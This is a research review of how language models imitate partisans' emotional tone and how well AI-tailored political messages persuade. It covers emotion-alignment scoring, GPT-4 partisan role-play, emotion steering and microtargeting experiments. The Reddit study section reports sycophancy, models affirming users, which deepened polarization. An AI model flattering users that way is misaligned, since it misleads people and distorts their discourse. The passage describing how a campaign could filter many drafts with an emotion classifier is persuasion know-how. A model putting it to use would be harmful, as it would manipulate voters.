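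The newsletter study also included an experiment that comes unusually close to testing emotional tailoring. It varied a newsletter's emotional tone while keeping the information the same. Partisans thought better of lawmakers who expressed negative emotions that matched their own, such as anger and disgust, but matching their positive emotions had no such benefit. The experiment measured opinions of the lawmaker, so an angry tone might make a county official more popular without winning any votes for Measure 12. Still, the result suggests that a model writing for partisans needs to be good at expressing anger in particular.

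### Scoring a model against a party

*Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely 36 language models matched the emotions of American liberals and conservatives. The researchers started with 270 million tweets on COVID-19 and about 12 million on abortion, and classed each user as liberal or conservative by the news outlets they linked to. About 9 million COVID-19 tweets remained after they dropped retweets, tweets on less divisive issues and tweets by people whose politics they could not estimate. They then divided the tweets into narrow topics, such as mask mandates or fetal rights, and kept only topics with at least 1,000 tweets from each side.

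Each model wrote 2,000 tweets per topic. Default prompts asked for a tweet on the topic, while partisan prompts asked for one, for example, "from a liberal/conservative viewpoint". He and colleagues wrote ten versions of each kind of prompt because small changes in wording can affect what a model writes. An automatic classifier then scored the human and model tweets for 11 emotions, including anger, disgust, fear, joy and optimism.

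The result is a score called affective alignment, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model's mix of emotions is closer to the group's:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - \mathrm{JSD}(\hat{D}_i, D_i)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of topics, $D_i$ is the mix of emotions in the group's tweets on topic $i$, and $\hat{D}_i$ is the mix in the model's tweets. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are. For two mixes $P$ and $Q$, it compares each with their average $M$:

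$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2 \frac{q_k}{m_k}}, \qquad m_k = \frac{p_k + q_k}{2}$$

The distance is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have no emotion in common.

Suppose the only emotions are anger, fear and optimism. The mix in tweets by a party's supporters is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and the mix in a model's tweets is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The average of the two is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Fear contributes nothing, because its share is the same in both. For the supporters, the sum is $0.6\log_2 1.5 + 0.2\log_2 0.5$, or about 0.151. The model's sum is the same, because its shares of anger and optimism are the supporters' shares swapped. The distance is therefore $\sqrt{0.151}$, or about 0.39, and the alignment is 0.61. If a partisan prompt moves the model to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the distance falls to about 0.10 and the alignment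 rises to 0.90.

The actual method has one more step. He and colleagues reasoned that confusing joy with love is a smaller error than confusing joy with anger, so they adjusted the mixes for how close the emotions are. They took the closeness from Plutchik's wheel, a psychological model that arranges emotions in a circle. In the table, the last column applies their weights to the example and rescales the results to sum to 1:

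| Text | Anger | Fear | Optimism | Alignment | Alignment with closeness weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party's supporters | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Too optimistic a model | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Same model, partisan prompt | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Too fearful a model | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The score's weights follow Plutchik's wheel, where anger sits opposite fear and fairly near optimism. A model that replaces anger with optimism is therefore penalized much less than one that replaces it with fear, though few readers would think a cheerful leaflet was close in tone to an angry one. The score also compares only proportions, so a mildly irritated set of tweets and a furious one could score the same.

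### What the 36 models wrote

Nearly all the models matched each side's emotional tone less closely than the two sides matched each other. For example, conservatives' tweets were usually closer in emotion to liberals' tweets than a model's tweets were, even when the prompt told the model to write as a liberal.

This result probably reflects how models differ from people on Twitter more than how they handle partisanship. Liberals and conservatives were reacting to the same events on the same website, and their emotions seem to have had a lot in common. The result also suggests that a party's emotional tone on a given topic may be less distinctive than the idea of partisan tailoring assumes.

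Partisan prompts had almost no effect on base models, which have learned only to continue text. They worked better on instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. On COVID-19, 8 of the 12 instruction-tuned models came closer to the side they were imitating, but either prompt brought their text closer to both sides. He and colleagues suggest that a word like "liberal" or "conservative" prompts the model to write about politics in general, which makes it sound more like anyone who argues about politics online. On abortion, the prompts made less difference.

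A stricter test is whether a model that writes as a conservative sounds more like conservatives than like liberals. On COVID-19, every instruction-tuned model failed this test, matching liberals better under either prompt and by nearly the same margin. On abortion, the models' default text showed no significant lean. He and colleagues think that because COVID-19 was so new, the models had learned about it mostly from social media, where liberals were more active, but they did not test this.

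Greater capability did not help models match people's emotional tone. GPT-3.5, one of the more advanced models in the test, was among the worst matches by default and the worst after partisan prompts. In a closer look at text about mask mandates written by GPT-3.5 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2, He and colleagues found that without a partisan prompt, both models expressed much less anger and disgust than people did, and much more optimism. Prompting the models to write as liberals changed little. When they wrote as conservatives, they expressed more negative emotions and came closer to the human mix.

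He and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to be relentlessly optimistic out of worry about harmful output. That is plausible, and it would mean that a model's default tone is worst at the emotion that helped lawmakers most in the newsletter experiment. However, this closer analysis covered two models and only a few topics. The partisan prompts also changed more than tone, since a tweet written as a conservative will often oppose mask mandates, and opposition tends to sound angrier than support. The study therefore measures how well models imitate partisans' positions and tone together, and does not show how well they would put a fixed argument into a partisan's tone.

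He and colleagues write that, in election campaigns, models that match the emotions and morals of different voter bases could "facilitate more resonant and effective communication". They list this among the benefits of alignment, alongside better mental health support, but did not test whether text matched in this way persuades anyone.

### Newer models and caricature

The models He and colleagues tested are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, used somewhat newer models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. They measured partisanship and rudeness instead of emotions, so their study is not a replication, but it does show what happens when a model has more than a party label to imitate.

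The models posed as 1,186 real users of X, formerly Twitter, who had discussed the 2024 presidential election. Each model replied to tweets that the real user had answered, which allowed a direct comparison of the replies. In one version, the model received only a score for the user's politics, with a short explanation of the scale. In the other, it received the user's name, profile and 30 of their tweets.

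With only the score, most models often failed to take the user's side. When replying as a Republican, DeepSeek favoured Republicans about 45 percent of the time. This rose to 95 percent when it had the user's own tweets. But with tweets, the models tended to exaggerate users' partisanship, and they wrote partisan replies for many politically neutral users. In one comparison, the share of neutral replies for these users fell from 71 to 13 percent.

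About 5 percent of real users' replies counted as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The models wrote very few toxic replies when given only a user's political score. When they were also given the user's tweets, Google's models wrote toxic replies more often than real users did, and nearly all the models tended to write replies more toxic than most of the tweets they were given. The models also overused political symbols. About 96 percent of real tweets contained no hashtag, while hashtags such as #MAGA appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often in the models' text as in real users' text. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did. The exaggeration affected both sides but was stronger for right-leaning users.

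The set-up may explain some of this. The prompts limited replies to 100 characters, which is enough for a slogan but not for much of an argument. Toxicity is also a poor measure of anger, since the angry Measure 12 leaflet expresses fury about lead pipes without insulting anyone.

Models exaggerate political positions too. In *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025), models that predicted Republicans' and Democrats' survey answers placed the parties further apart than they really were, and did so more than human guessers. But with emotions, models can also err towards blandness. People who took part in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) associated anger, disgust, fear and sadness mainly with Republicans, and joy and trust with Democrats. Three models drew weaker distinctions and associated trust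 more with Republicans. (These are feelings about the parties, which need not be the feelings that their supporters express.)

All of these tests probably understate what a determined campaign could achieve. Researchers study how a model behaves on average with a simple prompt, but a campaign needs only one good leaflet. It could supply recent messages from the right voters, request a hundred drafts, and use an emotion classifier like the one He and colleagues used to pick the draft closest to the party's mix. A staff member could then delete the hashtags. Readers still might not recognise the intended party, since a text can have the right mix of emotions without sounding like anyone they know.

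### Political discussion after ChatGPT

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied what happened when ordinary people began using a language model to write about politics. They analysed millions of comments in the largest political forum on the discussion site Reddit, from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They measured each comment's political leaning by comparing its phrases with those that each party uses in Congress.

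After the release, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' comments became more conservative. The average shift would move a typical author on either side into the most extreme 30 percent of that side. But the comments also became more civil. Toxicity fell enough to move a typical comment to around the 20th percentile of toxicity, and hostility fell too.

Wang and colleagues could not see who had used ChatGPT, so they estimated it from signs such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. This works better for large groups of comments than for single ones. Comments that were probably written with a model's help were more likely to agree with the post they answered. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, models' tendency to affirm what the user has said. Because most of the agreement was among people on the same side, it pushed the two sides apart.

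Wang and colleagues found no notable relationship between the use of models and the emotions in comments. This is a little surprising, because a model that avoids anger and favours optimism should have left some trace. People may have edited the drafts or asked for an angrier tone, or uncertain guesses about who used a model may have hidden a real difference. The comments were more civil, but model-written text cannot be the only reason, because comments that seemed entirely human were also more civil.

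The study compares the periods before and after a single date, so anything else that changed around then could be partly responsible for the results. Wang and colleagues checked several alternatives, including the 2022 midterm elections, and found them unlikely to explain the shift. The study mostly covers people expressing their own views, with no campaign choosing a tone for them, so it is much less informative about deliberate emotional tailoring than about what tends to happen without it.

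### Changing the emotion inside a model

Besides prompting a model, researchers can control its tone with a technique called steering. A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Researchers can find a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to an emotion, such as anger, and strengthen it while the model is writing. Steering requires direct access to the model's internal workings, which anyone can have with an open-weight model because its developer lets people download it.

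Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, in *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether steering a model's emotions also changes its politics. They used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that helps voters compare their views with those of the parties. Two of the three models were of little use for this, because their answers to 89 and 95 percent of the statements never changed. In the third, a small model from Mistral, positive emotions moved the answers to the left and negative emotions moved them to the right. The resulting ranking of parties stayed the same in all 84 versions of the test, so the shifts were too small or too scattered to change which party the model appeared to favour.

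Hollbeck and colleagues measured answers to a questionnaire, so their experiment does not show whether steering can make a leaflet sound like a particular party. It does suggest that tone and political content are partly connected inside at least one model. The mask mandate tweets hint at a similar connection, because GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used more negative emotions when writing as conservatives. A campaign that steered a model towards anger would therefore need to check that the leaflet still made the same case for Measure 12.

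## GPT-4 writing as a fellow partisan

A model's ability to imitate a party is distinct from its ability to persuade that party's voters. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write arguments in the voice of a Democrat or a Republican, a technique they call partisan role-play. They then measured whether readers' opinions moved further when the voice matched their own party. This is probably the closest existing test of whether a model persuades partisans better by sounding like them, although the prompts contained no mention of emotion.

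### Four kinds of author

The experiment ran in late 2023 with 2,501 Republicans and 2,454 Democrats. The researchers wrote a statement on each of three issues on which the parties disagree sharply: vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, US elections are rigged, and deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. Some messages argued for these statements and others against them, so "for" means the left-leaning position on vaccines and the right-leaning one on elections and deportations.

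The control group read no messages. Every other participant read three messages, one on each issue, all by the same type of author and either all for or all against. The four author types were GPT-4 writing as a Democrat, GPT-4 writing as a Republican, GPT-4 with no party voice, and a professional political consultant. With two directions for each author type, plus the control group, there were nine groups. Participants then answered four questions about each issue on scales from 0 to 100.

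For the party voices, the researchers told GPT-4 to adopt the "language and beliefs" of a partisan American Democrat or Republican and to choose arguments that such a person would find persuasive, even for positions the party usually opposes. They barred it from naming its party or mentioning liberals or conservatives, because earlier research had found that party labels are persuasive in themselves. The generic prompt asked only for a persuasive argument of the same length, about 187 words. Eight consultants, all Democrats, wrote 18 messages from a similar brief.

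The experiment can therefore measure a matching effect and a tailoring increment. The matching effect compares messages in the voice of the reader's own party (aligned) with messages in the other party's voice (misaligned). The tailoring increment compares aligned messages with messages in no party's voice. Every message in a party's voice is aligned for half the readers and misaligned for the other half, so a message that happens to be well written doesn't distort the matching effect.

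### Small differences and a confusing sign

Hackenburg and colleagues report every result as a difference in support for the original statement. A message that argues for the statement succeeds by raising support, so a positive number means that the aligned voice did better. A message that argues against it succeeds by lowering support, so there a positive number means that the aligned voice did worse. The table gives the reported numbers and then puts them all in the same direction, with confidence intervals calculated from the reported p-values:

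| Aligned voice compared with | Messages argued | Reported difference | Advantage of aligned voice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other party's voice | For | 1.71 | 1.71 | −0.4 to 3.8 |
| Other party's voice | Against | −0.58 | 0.58 | −1.6 to 2.8 |
| No party voice | For | 1.23 | 1.23 | −0.9 to 3.4 |
| No party voice | Against | 1.28 | −1.28 | −3.4 to 0.9 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The reported 1.23 and 1.28 are in opposite directions and almost exactly cancel out, although they look like two small successes for tailoring. Averaged over both directions, the matching effect is about 1.1 points (−0.4 to 2.7) and the tailoring increment is about zero (−1.5 to 1.5).

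GPT-4's generic messages, written without a party voice, were more persuasive than the consultants' by 3.01 points when arguing for the statements and by 2.35 points when arguing against them. By these numbers, a campaign would gain more by replacing its consultants' messages with generic ones from GPT-4 than by then asking GPT-4 to add a party voice.

That comparison may be unfair to consultants, however. GPT-4's lead came from right-leaning messages, and the two were about equally persuasive on left-leaning ones. The consultants' right-leaning messages were about as long as their others, so they did not obviously put less effort into them. But as Democrats, they may have been worse at arguing for positions they reject. Consultants also usually work in teams, over weeks, on things like slogans and speeches.

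### Where the party voice made a difference

The averages conceal two large matching effects. In this table, a positive number always means that the aligned voice was more persuasive:

| Message argued that | Aligned against other party's voice | Aligned against no party voice |
|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | 4.26 | 2.55 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | 3.69 | −0.33 |
| Deportations are a good solution | 1.21 | 1.48 |
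| Vaccine mandates are a good response | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Elections are not rigged | −0.55 | −2.44 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −1.41 | −1.06 |

Only the 4.26 and the 3.69 remain significant after a correction for running several tests. (The paper calls the result for "elections are not rigged" similar in size to the 2.55 above it. That is true, but by the paper's own sign convention it favours the generic message.)

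On vaccine mandates, the aligned voice did no better than the generic one, so a campaign against mandates would have lost nothing by sending everyone the generic message. The matching effect must have come from the misaligned voice, which did about 4 points worse than the generic message. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found the same pattern with their nonprofit advertisements, where a poor match hurt far more than a good match helped.

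The claim that elections are rigged is the best case for tailoring, and the experiment's *Supplementary Materials for Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models* make it possible to split the result by party:

| Message arguing that elections are rigged | Democrats' average agreement | Republicans' average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 19.6 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4 as a Republican | about 28 | 48.2 |
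| GPT-4 with no party voice | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4 as a Democrat | 35.0 | 46.8 |

The figure of about 28 is calculated from the other averages. Most of the effect came from Democrats, who agreed 3.7 points more after the message in a Democratic voice than after the generic one. The equivalent gain for Republicans was 1.4 points.

Moral reframing could explain this. Most Democrats reject the claim, so their agreement with it could rise a lot, and an argument built on their own values may have persuaded them where a standard one did not. But the Democratic voice may also have changed what the claim meant. Someone can call elections rigged because of gerrymandering or wealthy donors without believing that anyone tampered with the votes. If GPT-4 made that argument, it persuaded Democrats of something closer to what they already thought, and the tone may have contributed little.

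Reframing did not help to move Republicans towards the left-leaning position on elections, though it should have if reframing works in general. Republicans who read a Republican-voiced argument that elections are not rigged averaged 43.3 on the same scale, slightly above the 42.1 of those who read nothing. Being Democrats themselves was also not enough for the consultants to match GPT-4. Among Democrats, its messages in a Democratic voice beat theirs on rigged elections by 13 points.

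### Was the experiment too small?

Before collecting data, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated that they had about an 86 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. That is 2.5 points with the standard deviation assumed for Measure 12, and the added effect of tailoring could easily be smaller.

The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 1.1 points for each of the four main comparisons. Each comparison would have about a 44 percent chance of detecting a true advantage of 2 points, and about a 15 percent chance of detecting one of 1 point. Detecting a 1-point advantage reliably would take nine or ten times as many participants. The 0.43 points that personalisation added in the British chatbot experiments would have been too small to detect here.

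The experiment makes a large benefit from a party voice unlikely, at least for this model and prompt, though it cannot show that there is no benefit. Judging by the combined estimate, a party voice probably adds no more than 1.5 points on average, whereas the meta-analysis of motivational matching would have suggested about 9.

### Was the imitation too weak?

Readers correctly identified the party that GPT-4 was imitating only 46 percent of the time. This is hard to interpret on its own, because the question offered six answers, including two strengths of each party, and because readers could guess from the position as well as the voice. The generic messages provide a better baseline:

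| Author | Readers who guessed a Democrat | Readers who guessed a Republican |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as a Democrat | 51.1% | – |
| GPT-4 as a Republican | – | 41.6% |
| GPT-4 with no party voice | 44.8% | 35.4% |

When GPT-4 wrote as a party member, readers were only about 6 percentage points more likely to name that party. Most readers evidently didn't take the voice as a clear sign that the message came from their own side.

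Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have lacked enough information about the parties' beliefs, or may have learned only one stereotype of each party's members in training. They tested neither explanation, but both are plausible given the other evidence that models miss or exaggerate a party's tone. The task was also hard because GPT-4 could not use party labels and half of its messages defended the other party's usual position. Readers will tend to guess that a Republican wrote a case for deportations, even if the phrasing is Democratic.

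How much this matters depends on how writing in a party's voice is supposed to persuade. The similarity effect requires readers to see the writer as someone like them, so the experiment barely tested it. Moral reframing doesn't depend on that perception, because an argument from fairness can appeal to a liberal who has no idea who wrote it. The null result is therefore more discouraging for moral reframing by GPT-4 than for the similarity effect.

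It is also possible that matching a party's voice doesn't work. The averages are consistent with that, but the results on rigged elections and vaccine mandates make it hard to believe that voice never matters. The likeliest explanation is that GPT-4 imitated each party weakly, producing an effect too small for the experiment to distinguish from zero. That is some reassurance about campaigns that use a one-paragraph prompt and send whatever comes back, but much less about those that test dozens of drafts on real voters or openly claim to belong to the reader's party. Hackenburg and colleagues expect both practices to be more persuasive than what they tested.

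### Voice, values and emotion changed together

Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about emotional tone, because the prompt changed the arguments and the tone together, as in Hackenburg and Margetts's microtargeting experiment. For the same reason, the null result could reflect well-chosen values helping and a caricatured tone doing harm, with an average effect near zero. The emotional tone might also have hardly changed. Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure it, and a model asked for a persuasive argument of 187 words may produce much the same restrained prose for either party.

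Hackenburg and colleagues published all their messages and data, so this could be checked. An emotion classifier could score the 18 messages in each party's voice and the generic ones for comparison. That would show whether GPT-4 changed its emotional register, but 18 messages are too few to show whether the register affected opinions. Testing that would take a different experiment, in which a model rewrites the same argument in several registers, much as GPT-4o did for Chen and Eger. Each reader would then see the argument in their own party's register, the other party's or a neutral one.

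### Telling people which side a chatbot favours

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, did almost the reverse of the role-play experiment. They gave the model the same instructions in every group and varied what people believed about it. The participants were 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. In December 2025 and January 2026, GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, tried to talk each of them out of that belief in three short exchanges.

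Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data might bias it towards the other party's views. A second group read the same text with facts about the political donations and remarks of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from the other party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi. A third group read a general warning that AI systems can be biased, and a control group read nothing.

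| Before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| Warning of bias towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9 to 35) |
| The same warning, with Altman's politics | 0.86 | 28% (16 to 40) |

The general warning made almost no difference, so the drop in persuasion was not just a reaction to hearing that AI makes mistakes. People who received the strongest warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more than the control group. The drop was similar among Democrats and Republicans, and among strong and weak partisans.

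With the strongest warning, the chatbot lost about 8.5 points on a 0–100 scale, far more than GPT-4 lost on average when it wrote in the wrong party's voice. This may be partly because participants were told which side the chatbot favoured, while those in the role-play experiment had to infer GPT-4's side from its prose. If so, partisan similarity matters mostly when people notice it. But the warning also described the model as biased, which is a reason to distrust it regardless of tone. No group was told that the chatbot favoured their own party, so the experiment does not measure any benefit of looking like an ally.

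The chatbot kept about 72 percent of its effect when it looked like an opponent. An earlier experiment by Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, also found that people will take advice from the other side. In that experiment, 299 Democrats and Republicans consulted a version of GPT-3.5 secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. When dividing a city's spare funds between four services, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points after talking to the conservative version. The biased model influenced participants who recognised its bias about as much as those who did not, which seems to conflict with the warning experiment. But Fisher and colleagues did not control who recognised the bias, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

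### A partisan chatbot with a newer model

No published experiment appears to have repeated the role-play test with a newer model. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it used GPT-4.1 and told people which party the chatbot represented. The 1,983 Democrats and Republicans who took part in September 2025 each chose an issue they cared about and gave their opinion. They then discussed it with a chatbot that spoke for their own party or the other one and either agreed or disagreed with them.

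The conversations changed how people felt about the parties, at least for a while, but had no significant overall effect on their positions on the issue. In an analysis that left out pilot participants, people became 1.3 points more moderate after a chatbot writing as a fellow partisan disagreed with them and 0.6 points more moderate after one writing as an opponent did, compared with people whose fellow-partisan chatbot agreed with them. Neither shift was distinguishable from zero. The party label thus seems to have added little to persuasion, although this experiment was also too small to detect a one-point difference.

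Among people who talked to a fellow-partisan chatbot that mostly disagreed with them, only 53.6 percent noticed that it did. Kim and colleagues think the chatbot's respectful tone may have hidden the disagreement. Participants also thought that a chatbot represented its party poorly when it took an unexpected position. GPT-4 probably had the same difficulty when it argued for deportations as a Democrat, since a writer seems less like a member of a party when taking a position less typical of it. This is a problem for a campaign that wants to use a party's voice to win over people who disagree with it.

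### Party style and party content in campaign emails

In *But Their Emails!*, a doctoral thesis on campaign emails and texts, Thompson (2026) separated the style and content that the role-play prompt combined. Thompson used software to find patterns in the language of messages from the 2024 presidential campaign. Democratic messages, for example, were longer and used more words associated with reasoning. These patterns guided the writing of emails that combined one party's style with either party's content. None of the emails named a party, and 486 people rated how effective they were.

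As matching would predict, Democrats gave their highest ratings to emails with Democratic style and content and their lowest to emails with Republican style and content. But Republicans also gave their highest ratings to emails with Democratic style and content.

Thompson suggests that, without party labels, Republicans judged the emails by policy preference rather than party loyalty. But that would explain the result only if they preferred Democratic policies, at least as these emails presented them. The other party's email for a Republican is presumably a Democratic one, so both groups preferred the Democratic email. A simpler explanation may be that it was better written. In that case, the Democrats' ratings are not evidence of matching either, since they would have liked it whatever their politics.

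The ratings are also a poor guide to opinion change. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), people found a chatbot more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but changed their own opinion more after talking to one that opposed it, partly because people who already agree have less room to change their opinion. A campaign that asked supporters which email they found most effective could easily pick the one that changes the fewest minds.

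## Advertisements and messages written for one reader

Researchers disagree about whether political microtargeting works. In some experiments people prefer messages matched to them, and in others a generic message does as well or better. The experiments measured different things and compared the matched message with different alternatives, which explains some of the apparent disagreement. All of them used static messages, which people read or watch once and cannot answer.

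### Choosing among tested advertisements

Some of the best evidence for targeting comes from an experiment in which researchers matched advertisements to kinds of people rather than writing one for each reader. Ben Tappin and colleagues ran it online in 2022, and MIT News' *Study* describes the method. In the first stage, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video advertisements or, in the control group, received only basic information about a policy, which was either a proposed immigration law or universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). The researchers then used the results to train a machine-learning model that picked an advertisement for each kind of person.

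In the second stage, the researchers randomly assigned more than 5,000 people to four groups. One was again a control group. Another saw the advertisement that had done best overall, a third saw one picked at random, and the last saw the one the model chose for each person. The model based its choice on one to four characteristics, such as party, age or moral values. Testing these choices on a second set of people was important because part of the winner's lead in a first test is usually luck.

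The Measure 12 leaflets can show where a gain from targeting comes from. Suppose a first test found these effects on two parties' voters, in points:

| Leaflet | Party A | Party B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Angry | 5.2 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Hopeful | 0.6 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

A campaign that must send everyone the same leaflet should choose the neutral one, which gains 3 points on average. If it can send the angry leaflet to party A and the hopeful one to party B, it gains 5.1 points, or 70 percent more. But if both parties responded to each leaflet in the same way, targeting would add nothing. That is a real possibility, since political scientists have consistently found that advertisements have small, uniform effects, as Jacobs-Harukawa notes in *Does Microtargeting Work* (2021).

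Tappin and colleagues found that when the model targeted advertisements by one characteristic, such as party, they were about 70 percent more persuasive than the best single advertisement. If the best single advertisement moves opinion by 2 points, for example, targeting adds another 1.4. Using more characteristics added nothing. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting often seems to be a good idea but is "clearly not mind control". The benefit varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign.

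The result is fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to match a leaflet's tone to a reader's party, since that uses only one characteristic. But it doesn't show that tone made the difference, because the videos presumably also differed in their arguments and images, and the model chose whichever video worked, for whatever reason.

The method also depends on knowing how people responded. Rand points out that a company selling widgets learns who bought one and can keep improving its targeting, while a campaign rarely finds out whose mind it changed. Without this data, campaign staff have to guess. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that they guess badly, because they are more political than swing voters and struggle to set aside their own reaction to an advertisement.

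### Matching a message to a personality

One way to skip the testing is to describe the reader to a language model, which then writes what it predicts such a person would like. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Sandra Matz and colleagues tried this with GPT-3 and ChatGPT in seven experiments with 1,788 participants.

Matz and colleagues started with advertisements for iPhones. Each prompt was a single sentence, such as a request for an advertisement "for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" or for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants said which of two advertisements they found more effective, and by how much, and then took a personality test. The researchers report effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 means that people who were one standard deviation more extraverted leaned 0.3 standard deviations further towards the advertisement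 for extraverts.

| Trait | Effect with 120 participants | Effect with 471 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Openness to experience | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness | −0.17 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

The three significant effects replicated in the larger experiment, but all were smaller. Estimates often shrink after a small first study, because only a large estimate can reach significance in a small sample.

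ChatGPT wrote five speeches in favour of climate action, each aimed at people who care most about a different moral foundation. In one experiment, 192 people divided 100 points among the speeches according to how persuasive they found them. People who cared more about fairness, loyalty or authority gave more points to the matching speech (effects of 0.17 to 0.25), but there was no such pattern for care or purity. In another experiment, people said how much they would donate to each politician, up to $100. People who were one standard deviation more liberal favoured politicians with liberal-style speeches over those with conservative-style ones by about $2 more.

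In the strictest version, each of 320 people received just one climate speech, so they had nothing to compare it with. A matching speech still got better ratings (0.23), but it did not significantly affect how much people would donate (0.08). None of the experiments measured whether opinions on climate policy changed.

All but one of the experiments compared messages written for one kind of person with messages written for another. The exception compared personalised advertisements with generic ones. Matz and colleagues invited back earlier participants, whose personalities they already knew, and had ChatGPT write for each person's most pronounced trait. People who saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic one, on a scale that went up to $2,000. The confidence interval only just excluded zero. Personalising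 made no significant difference for Nike sneakers, so the Rome result is the collection's only evidence that personalised messages work better than generic ones.

Matz and colleagues count 33 effects across their experiments, with 30 in the expected direction and 20 significant. That is far more than chance would produce. But the tally combines results for products and politics, counts both ratings and willingness to pay, and includes several measures from the same people. It is much stronger evidence that readers like messages suited to them than that a campaign would gain votes.

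The speeches also differed more in values than in emotion. For people who value loyalty, ChatGPT wrote about protecting the places they love, and for people who value fairness, it wrote about poor communities suffering most. Both speeches then promise "a brighter and more hopeful future for all". ChatGPT seems to have used much the same upbeat tone for every reader, which fits with other evidence that models default to optimism.

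Simchon and colleagues tested only one trait, openness to experience, but they used real political advertisements that had run on Facebook in the UK. Software scored each text for how much it should appeal to people who like new experiences. In two experiments, 1,244 people rated ten of the advertisements for persuasiveness from 1 to 5 and took an openness test. The ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 for each standard deviation of distance between the reader's score and the advertisement's, which is equivalent to about 2 points on a 0–100 scale.

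Nobody had written those advertisements for a personality type, so Simchon and colleagues next asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rephrase existing ones for readers high or low in openness. With ChatGPT's versions, the rating fell by 0.03 per standard deviation, or about 0.75 points on a 0–100 scale. The effect was smaller with GPT-3's versions and just missed statistical significance. Rephrasing advertisements with the models matched them to readers less well than selecting from existing ones had.

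Simchon and colleagues call the combination of software that infers personality and a model that writes to suit it a "manipulation machine". They concede that the effects are small, but argue that small effects matter at scale. In their simulation, matching 100,000 people with advertisements that suit their personality would persuade about 2,490 more of them. However, the simulation counts people as persuaded if they rate an advertisement above the middle of the scale, which they can do without changing how they intend to vote. Simchon and colleagues defend the use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which ratings correlated with attitudes or intentions at 0.41, but that correlation leaves more than 80 percent of the variation unexplained. They showed that the machine would be cheap and easy to build, but the ratings suggest that it would not manipulate people very much.

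### Messages written from a voter's data

Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions instead, and their average result, in which GPT-4's generic messages did at least as well as its tailored ones, conceals large differences between issues. The table gives the effect of each kind of message in percentage points:

| Issue | Generic | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
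| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

On NATO, messages tailored to the right person beat messages tailored to the wrong one by almost 5 points, but the generic message did better than both. Without the generic message for comparison, the result would have looked like a clear success for microtargeting. The generic message's lead over the correctly tailored one was statistically significant on both NATO and China. On digital privacy, it made no difference whether GPT-4 had the right attributes or the wrong ones. Hardly any message worked on renewable energy, probably because most participants already supported the position.

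Giving GPT-4 more information about the reader didn't help. Each additional attribute added 0.13 points on average, which was indistinguishable from zero, and no single attribute was clearly more useful than another. This agrees with what Tappin and colleagues found, even though they chose among finished videos and GPT-4 wrote new text.

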